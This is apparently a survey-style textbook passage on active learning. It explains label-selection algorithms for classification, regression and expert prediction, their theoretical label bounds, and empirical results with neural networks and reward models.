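Experts can also look for examples themselves. Someone building a hate speech filter can find hate speech with a web search, while a random batch of text may contain none. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this as a search query. The learner describes a set of classifiers, and the expert returns an item that all of them get wrong, with its correct label, or reports that no such item exists.

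Asking an expert for an example that a whole set of classifiers gets wrong is more useful than asking for any mistake by one classifier. If the classifier is an interval, a counterexample just outside its edge would move the edge only slightly. An example that every remaining classifier gets wrong shows that the whole set is inadequate.

Their algorithm begins with the simplest class, such as the rule that labels everything 0. If a search finds a counterexample, the learner moves to a richer class, such as single intervals and then pairs of intervals. Between searches it requests labels as usual. It needs at most k + log₂(1/ε) searches to learn a union of k intervals, which rounds down to 12 when k = 3 and ε = 0.001. The number of labels grows only polynomially in k and log(1/ε), because the learner already knows an example in every interval and can start a binary search from it.

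Wang and Dughmi list region queries among the alternatives to constructed items. With a region query, the learner asks about a whole group of items at once. In the fraud problem, for example, it could ask whether a group of 500 accounts is free of fraud. With ten such answers, it would find the fraudulent account among 1,000 or learn that there is none.

The number of queries can understate the work of answering them. An investigator who has to open all 500 files to answer one region query saves no effort. Search queries have the same weakness when the answer is "none". If the true interval is empty, one search that finds nothing certifies the empty classifier, whereas certifying it with labels takes about 1/ε of them. But this guarantee assumes that the expert never misses an example that exists. A person who stops after an hour without finding one can't promise that, and if they missed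 one, the learner would certify a classifier that misses a whole interval.

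## Choosing which items to label as they arrive

In a stream, the learner sees each item once and has to request its label immediately or do without it. The stream learner in the threshold example skipped any item whose label it could infer. When labels are noisy, skipping items distorts the learner's estimates, because the labelled items are no longer a random sample. If a learner requests labels mostly for borderline essays, its classifier will make far more mistakes on the labelled essays than on essays in general.

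### Weighting each label by 1/p

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2009), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, correct for this by weighting the labels. The learner looks at each item, chooses a probability p, requests the label with that probability and counts a requested label 1/p times. An essay with p = 0.25 counts four times if the learner requests its label and not at all otherwise, so on average it counts once. The weighted error rate of any classifier is therefore an unbiased estimate of its true error rate as long as p is never zero, even if p depends on everything the learner has seen so far.

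A small p makes this estimate unreliable. Suppose a classifier mislabels 100 of 1,000 essays. With p = 0.5 for every essay, the learner finds about 50 of the mistakes and counts each one twice, so its estimate is typically between 90 and 110. With p = 0.1 it is typically between 70 and 130. With p = 0.01 the learner finds one mistake on average and counts each one it finds 100 times. The estimate still averages 100, but it is 0 in 37% of runs, 100 in another 37% and at least 200 in the rest.

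Lowering p, the probability of requesting an item's label, equally for all items saves no labels. The variance of each item's contribution grows with 1/p, so the learner needs 1/p times as many items and requests about the same number of labels. To save labels, it has to lower p only for items whose labels matter little.

Beygelzimer and colleagues keep a set of candidate classifiers whose weighted loss is close to the lowest. They set the query probability p to the largest difference in loss between any two candidates on the new item, under any possible label. If the loss counts mistakes, p is 1 where the candidates disagree and 0 where they agree, which is ordinary disagreement-based querying. Skipping an item when p is 0 does no harm, because all the candidates have the same loss on it. With a graded loss such as the logistic loss, two candidates that give an essay a 70% and a 75% chance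 of passing differ only slightly, so the learner seldom asks for its label.

After T items, the resulting classifier is about as good as a passive learner's with T labels. For losses that count mistakes, the active learner requests at most about θ(νT + √T) labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. With T = 10,000, θ = 2 and ν = 0.01, this bound is 400 labels. The νT term is unavoidable because of the agnostic lower bound.

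Beygelzimer and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 images of handwritten 3s and 5s. It used less than a third of the labels and did about as well as a learner that saw all of them. A simpler version trained ten decision trees on the first tenth of the data, set p, the probability of requesting a label, according to how much the trees disagreed, and never let p fall below 0.1. It used 65.6% of the labels, again without losing accuracy.

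*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2026) bounds the average gap between the final classifier's true error and its weighted error on the training data. The bound is inversely proportional to the smallest p allowed, so a lower limit of 0.1 makes it ten times looser than it would be if the user requested every label, other things being equal. A user can apply the bound to judge how far to trust the training estimate, but not to calculate how many labels selection saves.

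### Asking without a list of candidates

Keeping a set of candidates is slow for most classes, and if an approximation error or a wrong modelling assumption removes the best classifier from the set, the learner can never get it back. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* avoids keeping such a set. Like the 2007 algorithm of Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni, its algorithm compares the best classifier so far with the best one that gives the new item the opposite label, but it uses weighted error rates. Both algorithms request the label if the gap between the two error rates could be due to chance. If the gap is larger, the 2007 algorithm infers the label, while the newer one still requests it with a probability that shrinks as the gap grows.

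With the constants used in the paper's experiments, after 4,000 items the learner always requests the label if the gap is below about 14.5 percentage points. If the gap is 30 points, it requests the label 28% of the time and counts each label it receives about 3.5 times.

Because p, the probability of requesting a label, never reaches zero, the weighted sample gives unbiased error estimates for every classifier, including those in classes the learner never considered. Someone can later reuse the labels to train a different kind of model. Labels are harder to reuse when a method infers some of them, because the inferred labels depend on the original class being suitable.

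In the paper's experiments with decision trees, the algorithm gave almost no improvement over passive learning with the same number of labels on handwritten 3s and 5s. The improvement was moderate on all ten digits and large on KDDCUP99, a data set with much less noise. This fits the theory, in which the formula for the number of labels includes a term proportional to ν.

### Active Cover

Both methods can waste labels where classifiers disagree, for the same reason as in Price and Zhou's example with two groups of items. Suppose that on most items only one of 1,000 rival classifiers, a different one for each item, disagrees with the best classifier, and that on a few items half of them do. A learner that requests a label whenever two good classifiers disagree will request labels for both kinds of item.

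*Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (Huang, Agarwal, Hsu and colleagues, 2015) introduced an algorithm called Active Cover. Outside the region of disagreement, it never requests labels and uses the current best classifier's predictions instead. Inside the region, it requests each label with a probability set as low as possible while keeping the variance of every comparison between the current best classifier and a rival below a limit. The limit is looser for rivals that already look bad.

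The variance of such a comparison is roughly the share of items on which the two classifiers disagree, with each item weighted by 1/p. If a rival disputes only 0.1% of items and the learner requests their labels with probability p = 0.01, the variance is 0.1, the same as for a rival that disputes 10% of items when the learner requests every label. The learner can therefore use a low request probability for items that only one rival disputes. In Huang and colleagues' version of this example, Active Cover requests about √n labels from n items, while the earlier methods request a number proportional to n. For 10,000 items, that is about 100 labels instead of thousands, ignoring constants.

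There is one probability to choose for every possible item and one limit for every classifier, so the algorithm can't solve the problem directly. Instead, it builds a small group of classifiers called the cover. At each step it uses an ordinary training procedure to find the classifier whose variance limit is most badly violated, then adds that classifier to the cover or increases its weight. The probability of requesting an item's label then depends on the total weight of the classifiers in the cover that disagree with the current best classifier on that item. A larger cover takes more computation but saves more labels.

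Huang and colleagues tested an online approximation of Active Cover on 22 data sets of 1,000 to a million items, with nine random orderings of each and budgets of 10 to 10,240 labels. They measured test error across these budgets, giving equal weight to each doubling of the label count. The table shows the average reduction in this measure compared with passive learning at its default settings.

| Method | Settings tuned for each data set | One setting for all data sets |
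|---|---|---|
| Active Cover | 16.1% | 7.2% |
| Weighted labels, error-gap rule | 14.7% | 8.6% |
| Error-gap rule with inferred labels | 15.9% | 9.5% |
| Passive learning, tuned | 9.5% | 7.2% |

Much of the apparent gain came from tuning, which also helped passive learning. With one setting for all data sets, Active Cover had no real advantage over tuned passive learning. Tuning for each data set made it the best method, but this is hard in practice because it needs labelled validation data, which a user short of labels doesn't have. These 2015 experiments used linear models, so they are weak evidence about modern neural networks.

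### When the items are not random

Label-efficient prediction drops the earlier assumption that items come at random from a fixed distribution. In each of n rounds, N advisers each recommend an answer and the learner gives its own. The learner can find out the correct answer in at most m rounds, and an opponent may choose all the items and answers. No learner can guarantee few mistakes under these conditions, so the measure of performance is regret, which is the number of mistakes the learner makes beyond those of the best single adviser.

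*Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2004) shows that the best possible regret over n rounds, with N advisers and m labels, is of order n·√(ln N/m). The textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games* describes a method that achieves this. The learner gives each adviser a weight and, in each round, follows one at random with probability proportional to its weight. It requests the correct answer with a probability of about m/n. When it gets the answer, it reduces the weights of the advisers who were wrong, counting each mistake as n/m mistakes.

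The coin toss keeps the opponent from knowing which rounds the learner will check. If the learner checked every tenth round, the opponent could make a bad adviser correct in exactly those rounds.

The formula follows from the known result that a learner seeing every answer has regret of order √(m ln N) over m rounds. The label-efficient learner in effect plays m such rounds, each standing for n/m real ones, so its regret is of order (n/m)·√(m ln N) = n·√(ln N/m). No method can do much better. If one adviser is right more often than the others by a small margin γ, identifying it takes about ln N/γ² answers. With m answers, the learner can't reliably identify an adviser whose advantage is below about √(ln N/m), and missing it adds that much regret in every round.

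Suppose a bank screens n = 100,000 payments with N = 10 competing fraud rules and can investigate m = 1,000 of the payments. With the right settings, the method's average regret is at most n·√(2 ln N/m), or about 6,800 mistakes. Investigating 10,000 payments lowers this bound to about 2,100, and investigating all of them lowers it to about 680. Using 1,000 rules instead of ten raises each bound by only about 70%.

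The regret per round is the excess error ε, so about ln N/ε² labels are needed. This is the agnostic passive rate, with ln N in place of the VC dimension. Against an opponent, choosing the rounds cleverly therefore saves no labels over choosing them at random.

If investigating a payment costs the bank as much as a mistake, the bank should investigate about 2,300 payments, for a total cost equal to that of about 6,800 mistakes. This total grows as n^(2/3), and *Prediction Learning and Games* shows that no learner can improve on that rate.

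Regret also depends on when the expert answers. In the standard problem, the learner sees the correct answer only after it acts. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) lets the learner ask for the best action before it acts. With k questions over T rounds, and feedback only in those rounds, the regret falls from about T/√k to about T²/k² once k is large enough. With a million rounds and 31,600 questions, the regret is about 1,000 instead of 5,600, ignoring constants and logarithms. Asking in advance offsets the extra mistakes that larger weight adjustments would cause, so the learner can make larger adjustments and settle on a good action sooner.

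### Asking when the vote is close

*Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven, 2023) describes a learner that requests labels more often when its advisers' weighted vote is close to a tie. It always requests enough labels to achieve the best possible worst-case regret, even if an opponent chooses the data. If one adviser is strictly better than the others on average, it needs only about √n labels over n rounds, or about 220 for 50,000 rounds.

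In a simulation with 50,000 rounds and 225 advisers under Tsybakov noise, the learner's regret was only slightly higher than that of a learner that saw every label. It requested far fewer labels at α = ⅔ than at α = ½, as the theory predicts, since a larger α means fewer items whose two possible labels are almost equally likely.

### Margins and confidence in linear models

The same idea works with a linear model instead of advisers. Suppose each item is a vector x of length at most 1, and the expert answers 1 with probability ½ + w·x/2 for some unknown vector w. The size of w·x, called the margin, is larger the further this probability is from ½. The learner estimates w by regression on the labels it has requested. For each new item, it calculates a confidence width, which is small if it already has labels for many similar items. It requests a label only if the estimated margin is smaller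 than this width. Otherwise it predicts the label its estimate favours, which is very probably the one the expert is more likely to give.

For example, suppose every invoice belongs to one of several unrelated types and the width after k labels of one type is 3/√k. If the expert marks 80% of the invoices of some type, the margin is 0.6 and the learner stops requesting labels for that type after about 25. If she marks 53%, the margin is 0.06 and the learner needs about 2,500 labels.

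In general, the learner requests an item's label only if the item's true margin is at most twice the width. Each label narrows the width for similar items, and in d dimensions the squared widths of all requested items add up to about d², ignoring logarithms. So if every item has a margin of at least γ, the learner requests about d²/γ² labels, regardless of how many items arrive or in what order.

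Under Tsybakov noise, some items have margins close to zero, and the number of labels requested depends on how common those items are. For random items and the essay teacher (α = ½), the share of essays with a margin below γ is about γ. Ignoring the dimension, the learner may request labels for all of those, about nγ essays, and for about 1/γ² others. The total is smallest at γ = n^(−1/3), which gives about n^(2/3) labels. With 1,000 essays, the learner requests about 100 labels and has an excess error of about 0.01, which matches the best active rate in the noise table. For any α, the number of labels grows as n^((2−2α)/(2−α)). Huang and colleagues prove the same rate for Active Cover if the disagreement coefficient is bounded.

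### The eluder dimension

The order of the items can also matter even when the labels have no noise. Suppose the correct cut-off is 0.5 and an opponent presents 3,000 items that fall steadily from 1 towards 0.5. Earlier answers never determine the next label, because the cut-off could always lie just above the new item. A learner that requests every label it can't infer would make 3,000 requests, compared with about 16 if the same items arrived in random order.

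The eluder dimension measures this worst case. For classifiers, it is the length of the longest sequence of items in which each item has some classifier that agrees with the correct one on all earlier items but not on that item. Such a learner never requests more labels than the eluder dimension. The star number is defined the same way, except that the classifier must also agree with the correct one on all later items. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021) points out that the star number is therefore never larger than the eluder dimension and can be arbitrarily smaller. For thresholds, the star number is 2 and the eluder dimension is infinite.

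*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the eluder dimension of a class is finite if and only if both its star number and its threshold dimension are finite. The threshold dimension is the length of the longest list of items on which the class contains a copy of the threshold problem. It is finite exactly when a learner can learn even if an opponent chooses the items and the labels.

These two cases are enough because every long eluder sequence contains one of them. In an eluder sequence, each item has a rival that agrees with the correct classifier on all earlier items, but its labels on later items are unrestricted. By Ramsey's theorem, any such sequence of 4^k items contains k items whose rivals either all agree with the correct classifier on the later items among those k, or all disagree with it there. The k items form a star if the rivals agree and a threshold problem if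 they disagree.

For real-valued functions, the eluder dimension counts an item only if a rival's value on it differs from the correct one by more than some ε, while the squared differences on the earlier items add up to at most ε². Linear functions in d dimensions have an eluder dimension of about d·log(1/ε), which is why the margin rule can handle items in any order. Halfspaces in two or more dimensions have an infinite eluder dimension if the definition uses only their labels, because a tiny change in the score can reverse the label of an item near the boundary. A minimum margin excludes such items.

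## Selecting labels for regression and numerical scores

In regression, the learner predicts a number, such as a repair cost, an exam mark or the score a reward model gives an answer, and the expert's label is also a number. The usual measure of error is the mean squared difference between prediction and label, so ε now stands for the excess in mean squared error. An ε of 0.01 means predictions are typically about 0.1 away from those of the best model in the class.

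Binary search worked for thresholds because one answer determined the labels of hundreds of other items. A numerical label for one item rarely determines the labels of others. If an expert's independent estimates of a repair cost scatter around the true cost with variance σ², the average of n estimates has a mean squared error of σ²/n. The learner therefore needs σ²/ε labels to reach a mean squared error of ε, which is 100 labels for σ = 1 and ε = 0.01.

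In regression, unlike in classification, no item needs fewer labels than any other if the noise is equal everywhere, because the learner has to average out the noise wherever its predictions must be accurate.

### Smooth functions and functions with jumps

Suppose the learner wants to map a quantity, such as soil moisture, over a d-dimensional region and can take a noisy measurement at any point. If the quantity's slope is bounded, the learner can cut the region into cells and average the measurements in each. On an interval of length 1, with noise of standard deviation σ = 1 and a slope of at most 1, using ten cells with 100 measurements each limits the squared error from noise and from variation within a cell to about 0.01 each. All the cells are equally hard to estimate, so spreading the 1,000 measurements evenly is about as good as any other plan.

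Castro, Willett and Nowak, in *Faster Rates in Regression via Active Learning*, prove this for smooth functions in general. The smoothness q is 1 for functions with bounded slope and larger for functions whose slope also changes gradually. After n measurements, the expected squared error of the best active learner is at least of order n^(−2q/(2q+d)), which is also the passive rate. Both learners therefore need about 1/ε^(1+d/(2q)) labels to reach an expected squared error of ε, and selection can save at most a constant factor.

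The result is different for a function that is constant except for jumps, like a map of two soil types with a sharp border. A rough estimate is enough away from the border, so nearly all the error comes from not knowing exactly where the border runs. With n measurements spread evenly, neighbouring points are about n^(−1/d) apart, and the learner misjudges a strip of about that width along the border, so the passive rate is n^(−1/d). If the learner could place every measurement on the border, which has only d − 1 dimensions, neighbouring points would be about n^(−1/(d−1)) apart. Castro and colleagues give n^(−1/(d−1)) as the lower bound for active learning.

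Their algorithm uses half its measurements for a preview and the other half near the border that the preview finds. Suppose it has 2,000 measurements on a square and the two levels differ by much more than the noise. The first 1,000 give ten measurements in each cell of a 10 × 10 grid. A border that runs once across the square passes through about ten cells, so the second 1,000 put 100 measurements in each of those. This locates the border to within about 0.01 of the square's side, a precision that would take 10,000 evenly spread measurements.

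If the preview misses part of the border, the second half does not correct the mistake. This can happen when the border runs almost along a grid line and cuts only a sliver off a cell. The algorithm therefore repeats the preview analysis on d + 1 grids, each shifted slightly. The proof also assumes that the border has no infinitely sharp points.

The table shows the labels for ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms.

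| Dimension d | Passive, 1/ε^d | Preview and refinement, 1/ε^(d−1+1/d) | Active lower bound, 1/ε^(d−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 46,000 | 10,000 |

More rounds of refinement bring the rate arbitrarily close to the lower bound. In two dimensions that bound is 1/ε, the rate for estimating a single average, so selection never gives the exponential savings here that it gives when learning a noise-free threshold.

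### Choosing items for a linear fit

Linear regression predicts w·x for an item x with d measurements, and the learner has to find the d coefficients in w. If a linear model is correct and the noise has the same variance σ² everywhere, the variances of the fitted coefficients depend only on which items the learner labels, so the learner can choose all the items before it sees any label. Statisticians call choosing items this way optimal design.

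For a straight line fitted to items between −1 and 1, the variance of the slope is σ² divided by the sum of x² over the labelled items. The average x² is 1/3 for items spread evenly and 1 for items at the two ends. With σ = 1, the learner needs 300 random labels to reduce the variance of the slope to 0.01, but only 100 if it labels half at each end. The saving is smaller for predictions, whose average squared error falls to 0.01 with 200 random labels or about 133 at the ends.

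So the best design depends on the goal. *Online A-Optimal Design and Active Linear Regression* (2019) aims to recover the coefficients themselves, and an A-optimal design minimises the sum of the variances of their estimates. The end-point design also assumes a linear relationship, because labels at the two ends give no information about a bend in between.

Selection matters more when a few unusual items carry all the information about one coefficient. Suppose a company has 10,000 machines, of which 9,990 are a standard model and ten are prototypes. The learner has to predict one repair cost for each type, so d = 2. Estimates have a standard deviation of $10 around the average for each type, and prototypes cost $1,000 more to repair. Without a labeled prototype, a learner that predicts the standard cost for every machine is wrong by $1,000 on 0.1% of them, which raises the mean squared error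 from 100 to 1,100. A random sample needs about 2,600 machines to have a 95% chance of including a prototype.

Leverage scores identify such items without any labels. The leverage of item xᵢ is

xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ,

where X is the table of all items. It is the largest share of the total Σ(w·xⱼ)² that item i can account for under any choice of w. Scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to d. Each prototype has a leverage of 1/10, because all ten share one coefficient, and each standard machine has 1/9,990. A learner that samples in proportion to leverage therefore takes half its labels from each type, and six labels include both types 97% of the time.

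Chen and Price (2017), in *Active Regression via Linear-Sample Sparsification*, compare the number of labels each method needs to keep the excess error below ε times the error of the best linear fit. Their guarantee needs no assumption about the labels, and ε is relative, so 0.1 means 10% more error than the best fit. In the worst case and up to constants, the counts are

- K·log d + K/ε for random labelling, where K/d is the ratio of the highest leverage to the average,
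- d·log d + d/ε for leverage-score sampling,
- d/ε for Chen and Price's algorithm, which no method can improve on.

The term d·log d comes from drawing items independently. If the pool has 100 equally large groups, each with its own coefficient, random draws take about 520 labels on average to reach every group, although 100 would be enough. Chen and Price avoid the extra log factor by making each draw depend on the earlier ones, so that the sample soon covers every direction. The draws still have to be random, because an opponent who could predict which items the learner would label could put all the errors there.

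For example, a polynomial of degree 19 has d = 20 coefficients, and on the interval from −1 to 1 it can swing much more near the ends than in the middle, so K is d² = 400. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the formulas give 5,200 labels for random items, 260 for leverage scores and 200 for Chen and Price's method. The figure for random items assumes the noise is concentrated where it does most harm. With equal noise everywhere, random labelling also needs only about d/ε labels once it has covered the ends properly, which takes about 1,200.

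The unlabelled pool doesn't have to be larger than the sample a passive learner would have labelled. Chen and Price's algorithm needs K·log d + K/ε unlabelled items and labels for only d/ε of them. This reduces the number of labels by a factor of at most K/d, up to a logarithm. That factor can be very large, but it doesn't grow as ε shrinks.

Very few labels are enough for a weaker guarantee. Volume sampling draws exactly d items and favours sets whose items point in very different directions. With d = 10, ten labels give an expected squared error at most 11 times that of the best fit.

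### Unequal noise

Sabato and Munos (2014), in *Active Regression by Stratification*, study linear regression when some labels are noisier than others and the linear model may be wrong. They note that passive learning needs about 1/ε labels and that active learning can't in general reduce this by more than a constant factor, but that factor can be large.

Suppose a school wants to estimate the average mark in a large batch of work. This is a regression with a single coefficient. Short exercises make up 90% of the batch, and their marks have a standard deviation of 1. Long essays make up the other 10%, and their marks have a standard deviation of 9. Both kinds have the same average mark, but the school doesn't know this.

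With random labels, the average of n marks has variance (0.9·1 + 0.1·81)/n = 9/n. The variance is lower if the school labels each kind in proportion to its share of the batch times its standard deviation. Both products are 0.9, so half the labels go to exercises and half to essays. To correct for the uneven sample, each exercise mark gets a weight of 1.8 and each essay mark a weight of 0.2. The variance is then (0.9·1 + 0.1·9)²/n = 3.24/n, so 324 labels give the same precision as 900 random ones.

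This formula averages the standard deviations and then squares the result, while the passive formula averages their squares. Selection can reduce the number of labels by at most a factor of one over the smallest group's share, which is tenfold here. The school would reach that limit if exercises had no noise. If every item has the same noise and the same leverage, the two formulas give the same result and selection saves no labels.

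Sabato and Munos show that the best labelling rate is proportional to the square root of the product of leverage and noise variance. If noise is equal across the machines, only about 3% of labels should go to prototypes. Leverage-score sampling gives them half, because it must also work when the expert's estimates are erratic only on prototypes.

The learner seldom knows the noise levels in advance. Sabato and Munos use m^(4/5) of a budget of m labels to estimate them, half for a rough first fit and half to measure how far the labels in each group fall from that fit. This uses about a quarter of a budget of 1,000 labels and a tenth of a budget of 100,000.

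Other goals lead to other allocations. To estimate each group's average equally well, the school would have to label in proportion to each group's variance, so about 99% of its labels would go to essays. If it knew that the two averages were the same, it should label only exercises, and 100 labels would be enough. That plan would fail badly if the averages differed.

Giving noisy items more labels is right for predicting numbers, because an error in the estimate for a noisy item counts in full. It can be a mistake in classification, because choosing the wrong class for an item whose label is nearly a coin flip adds little error. *Neural Active Learning on Heteroskedastic Distributions* (2022) tested a learner that always requested labels for the items it was least sure of, using a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes, one of which had noisy labels. The learner chose almost only items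 from the noisy class and ended up with a very poor boundary. A method that spread its labels over the data solved the problem almost perfectly.

### Learning a probability from yes-or-no answers

In logistic regression, the expert answers 0 or 1, as in classification, but the learner has to predict a number, as in regression. That number is the probability of a 1, which the model takes to be 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)). Zhou, Price and Nguyen (2025), in *Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression*, measure error as the root mean squared difference between predicted and true probabilities, denoted ε here.

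How much selection saves depends on how steep the curve is. If the probabilities are all near one half, each label is nearly a coin toss, and the learner has to average out noise everywhere. If the curve rises from almost 0 to almost 1 within a tiny stretch, the problem is nearly the threshold problem again. Misplacing the rise by t makes the predictions wrong by almost 1 on a share t of the items, so the error is about √t. To get an error of 0.01, the learner has to place the rise to within 0.0001, which took about 30,000 random labels or 15 steps of binary search in the threshold example. For a target error of ε, the passive count grows with 1/ε² and the active count with log(1/ε).

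A learner that requests a label wherever the remaining classifiers disagree would request almost every label in logistic regression, because two logistic models give slightly different probabilities almost everywhere. Zhou and colleagues instead extend Price and Zhou's method of weighted classifiers. The learner requests the label of the item on which the weighted candidates' predictions differ most from their average. It then multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate gave to the observed label.

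Even on such an item, a single answer may not raise the correct candidate's weight. Suppose the true probability of a 1 is one half, and the candidate that predicts this has 1% of the weight. The rest is split equally between a candidate that always predicts 1 and one that always predicts 0. An answer of 1 eliminates the candidate that always predicts 0 and halves the weight of the correct one, so after rescaling the correct candidate still has 1%. If the learner asks twice, it gets one 0 and one 1 half of the time, and then only the correct candidate survives. The algorithm therefore asks every question twice, which works only if the expert's two answers are independent.

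Zhou and colleagues compare their algorithm with the best possible one for the same pool and class. If the best algorithm needs m labels to reach an error of ε/2, theirs reaches an error of 17ε with probability at least 0.7, using at most d² times a power of m labels, up to logarithmic factors. Repeating the procedure raises the probability. So whenever some algorithm needs only a power of log(1/ε) labels, theirs does too, apart from the factor d². But the power of m in the proof is 32, which gives 10³² for m = 10. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that the true power is 2 or even 1. The algorithm also has to know m to set its number of rounds, and they haven't proved that it runs in polynomial time.

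The experiments used a simpler version in which each question is asked once. The table gives the number of labels each method needed to reach a chosen accuracy on the training data.

| Method | Artificial data, 100 dimensions, 82.5% accuracy | Musk molecules, 92.5% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 601 | 249 |
| Experimental design (Katz-Samuels and colleagues) | 889 | 762 |
| Random labelling | 961 | 676 |
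| Leverage-score sampling | 1,024 | 656 |

The method saved 37% of the labels on the artificial data and 63% on the task of classifying molecules as musks or non-musks. As expected, leverage scores gave no advantage on the artificial data, because its items were spread evenly over a cube and none was very unusual. The evidence is limited to two data sets with one accuracy target each, and the savings are far from exponential.

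### Predicting a cost for each label

Often a learner predicts numbers only to make a choice, so it doesn't need all of them to be accurate. For example, a support desk may have to send each request to one of four departments, and some mistakes waste more time than others. In this kind of problem, called cost-sensitive classification, the learner predicts the cost of each option and chooses the one with the lowest predicted cost. It may ask the expert for the cost of a single option on a single request.

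Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and colleagues (2017), in *Active Learning for Cost-Sensitive Classification*, present an algorithm called COAL. It keeps all cost functions whose squared error on past answers is close to the lowest, and works out the range of costs they predict for each option. It asks about an option only if that option could still be the cheapest and its range is wide. Suppose the 400th request gives these ranges, on a scale from 0 to 1:

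| Department | Predicted cost | Does COAL ask? |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | 0.10 to 0.30 | yes |
| Technical support | 0.20 to 0.40 | yes |
| Legal | 0.25 to 0.27 | no, the range is narrower than 0.05 |
| Sales | 0.60 to 0.95 | no, billing is certainly cheaper |

The width limit for the i-th request is 1/√i, which is 0.05 here and falls as i grows. A pure regression learner would query sales first because that range is the widest, even though the answer can't change the decision.

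The savings depend on the gap between the lowest cost and the next lowest. If this gap is always at least τ (Massart noise) and the disagreement coefficient is bounded, the number of questions grows only with log n, where n is the number of requests. Under the corresponding Tsybakov condition, it grows as a power of n with exponent below 1. Without any such condition, the guarantee is hardly better than for passive learning. COAL needs only a least-squares regression procedure, so it runs in polynomial time when the cost functions form a convex set.

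Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested a faster approximation of COAL on two sets of images and a collection of 781,000 news texts with 103 topics, where the cost of a wrong label was its distance from the right one in a tree of categories. With a suitable setting, COAL reached about the same cost as passive learning with 8 to 32 times fewer questions. The expert had to look at only 2 to 16 times fewer items, because COAL asked at least one question about most items. The number of items is the better measure when reading an item takes most of the expert's time. On the news texts, COAL saved nothing for about the first 256,000 questions, because any word it hadn't seen before made the predicted cost range as wide as possible.

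Two simpler rules were hardly better than passive learning on the larger image set. One queried either all options or none, and the other used only the width of the range, so the saving there depended on both choosing options individually and using more than the range's width.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also used COAL on tasks where a computer calculates the costs from how the choice for one word affects the labels of the rest of the sentence. COAL needed about a quarter of the calculations to find names in Wikipedia text, but saved very little in marking parts of speech.

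## Measured savings with neural networks and reward models

COAL needed 8 to 32 times fewer questions than passive learning, but savings that large are rare with deep neural networks. In a typical experiment, researchers hide the labels of a public data set and train a network on a small random sample. A selection method then chooses which labels to reveal next, often a few hundred at a time, and the researchers retrain the network after each batch. They compare the results with those of the same network trained on the same number of labels chosen at random.

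Many selection methods are forms of uncertainty sampling, which selects the items with the least certain predictions and lacks the guarantees of the earlier algorithms. Margin sampling picks items whose two most likely classes have the closest predicted probabilities. Entropy sampling picks items whose predicted probabilities are spread most evenly over all the classes. Diversity methods such as Coreset instead spread the labels over the pool, so that every unlabelled item resembles a labelled one. Badge combines uncertainty and diversity.

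### Image classifiers

Published gains are hard to compare because the conditions differ. *An Empirical Study on the Efficacy of Deep Active Learning* (2022) lists the settings used to test ten methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The initial random sample ranges from 0.2% to 10% of the data, and the training lengths and optimisers also differ. According to the survey *Deep Active Learning for Computer Vision* (2022), the accuracy reported for labelling randomly chosen examples differs significantly between papers, and one method beat this baseline in its own paper but lost to it in another.

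Much of active learning's early advantage disappeared when researchers used data augmentation, which trains the network on flipped, cropped and otherwise altered copies of the labelled images. In *Parting with Illusions about Deep Active Learning* (2019), one method beat labelling randomly chosen images by 1.4% on CIFAR-100 without augmentation. With augmentation, every method improved greatly and the differences between them became insignificant.

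Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025), in *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, compared selection with augmentation and with pretraining, in which the network first learns from other images or from the unlabelled pool. They trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and 60,000 photographs of six kinds of place. They added 500 labels at a time, up to budgets of 10,000, 30,000 and 20,000 respectively, and ran every experiment 20 times. They measured test accuracy averaged over all the rounds.

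Selection alone improved this average by 1–4% over labelling randomly chosen examples. Augmentation and pretraining improved it by up to 60% without selection. These are relative gains, so from an average accuracy of 50%, a 4% gain would reach 52% and a 60% gain would reach 80%.

Werner and colleagues then gave every method the best combination of augmentation and pretraining for each data set. Only three of the seven selection methods (Badge, margin sampling and Galaxy) consistently beat random labelling, and they did about equally well. Coreset did not beat it reliably. Selection also took far more computing, since collecting 30,000 labels in batches of 500 means training the network 60 times.

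Even a gain of a few percentage points in accuracy can save many labels. Suppose accuracy under random labelling rises from 90% with 8,000 labels to 91% with 10,000. A method that reaches 91% with 8,000 needs a fifth fewer labels.

Tuning can use up such a saving, because a user can try any number of training settings on one set of random labels, but a selection method selects different examples to label under each setting. *Does Deep Active Learning Work in the Wild?* (2023) tested eleven methods on eight regression problems while varying one of their settings. Most methods sometimes did worse than random labelling, and some frequently did much worse. *Deep Active Learning* (2024) compared classification methods under the same conditions. None decisively beat entropy sampling, and some did not consistently beat random labelling. These results agree with those for Active Cover, whose advantage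 over tuned passive learning depended on tuning it separately for each data set.

### The cold start

Uncertainty sampling can select poorly when the network has been trained on too few labels, which is called the cold-start problem. A random sample of 100 labels from CIFAR-100 misses about 37 of the 100 classes on average. The network assigns photographs from those classes to classes it has seen, sometimes with high confidence. When confidence is high, uncertainty sampling skips these photographs and uses its labels to distinguish the classes already in the sample. With 500 random labels, fewer than one class is missing on average.

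Diversity methods have less trouble at this stage because they don't need labels to choose examples. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, saw this difference when their learners requested human comparisons of chatbot answers in batches of 50. D-optimal design, which spreads labels to reduce the overall uncertainty about the model's coefficients, did well early but then improved little. Uncertainty sampling lagged at first and later caught up with the best method.

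Published experiments can start with too many labels to show this problem. A method that starts from 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images has 5,000 labels, while one that starts from 0.2% has 100. If an expert can label only a few hundred items, most of that labeling may happen early, when uncertainty estimates are least reliable.

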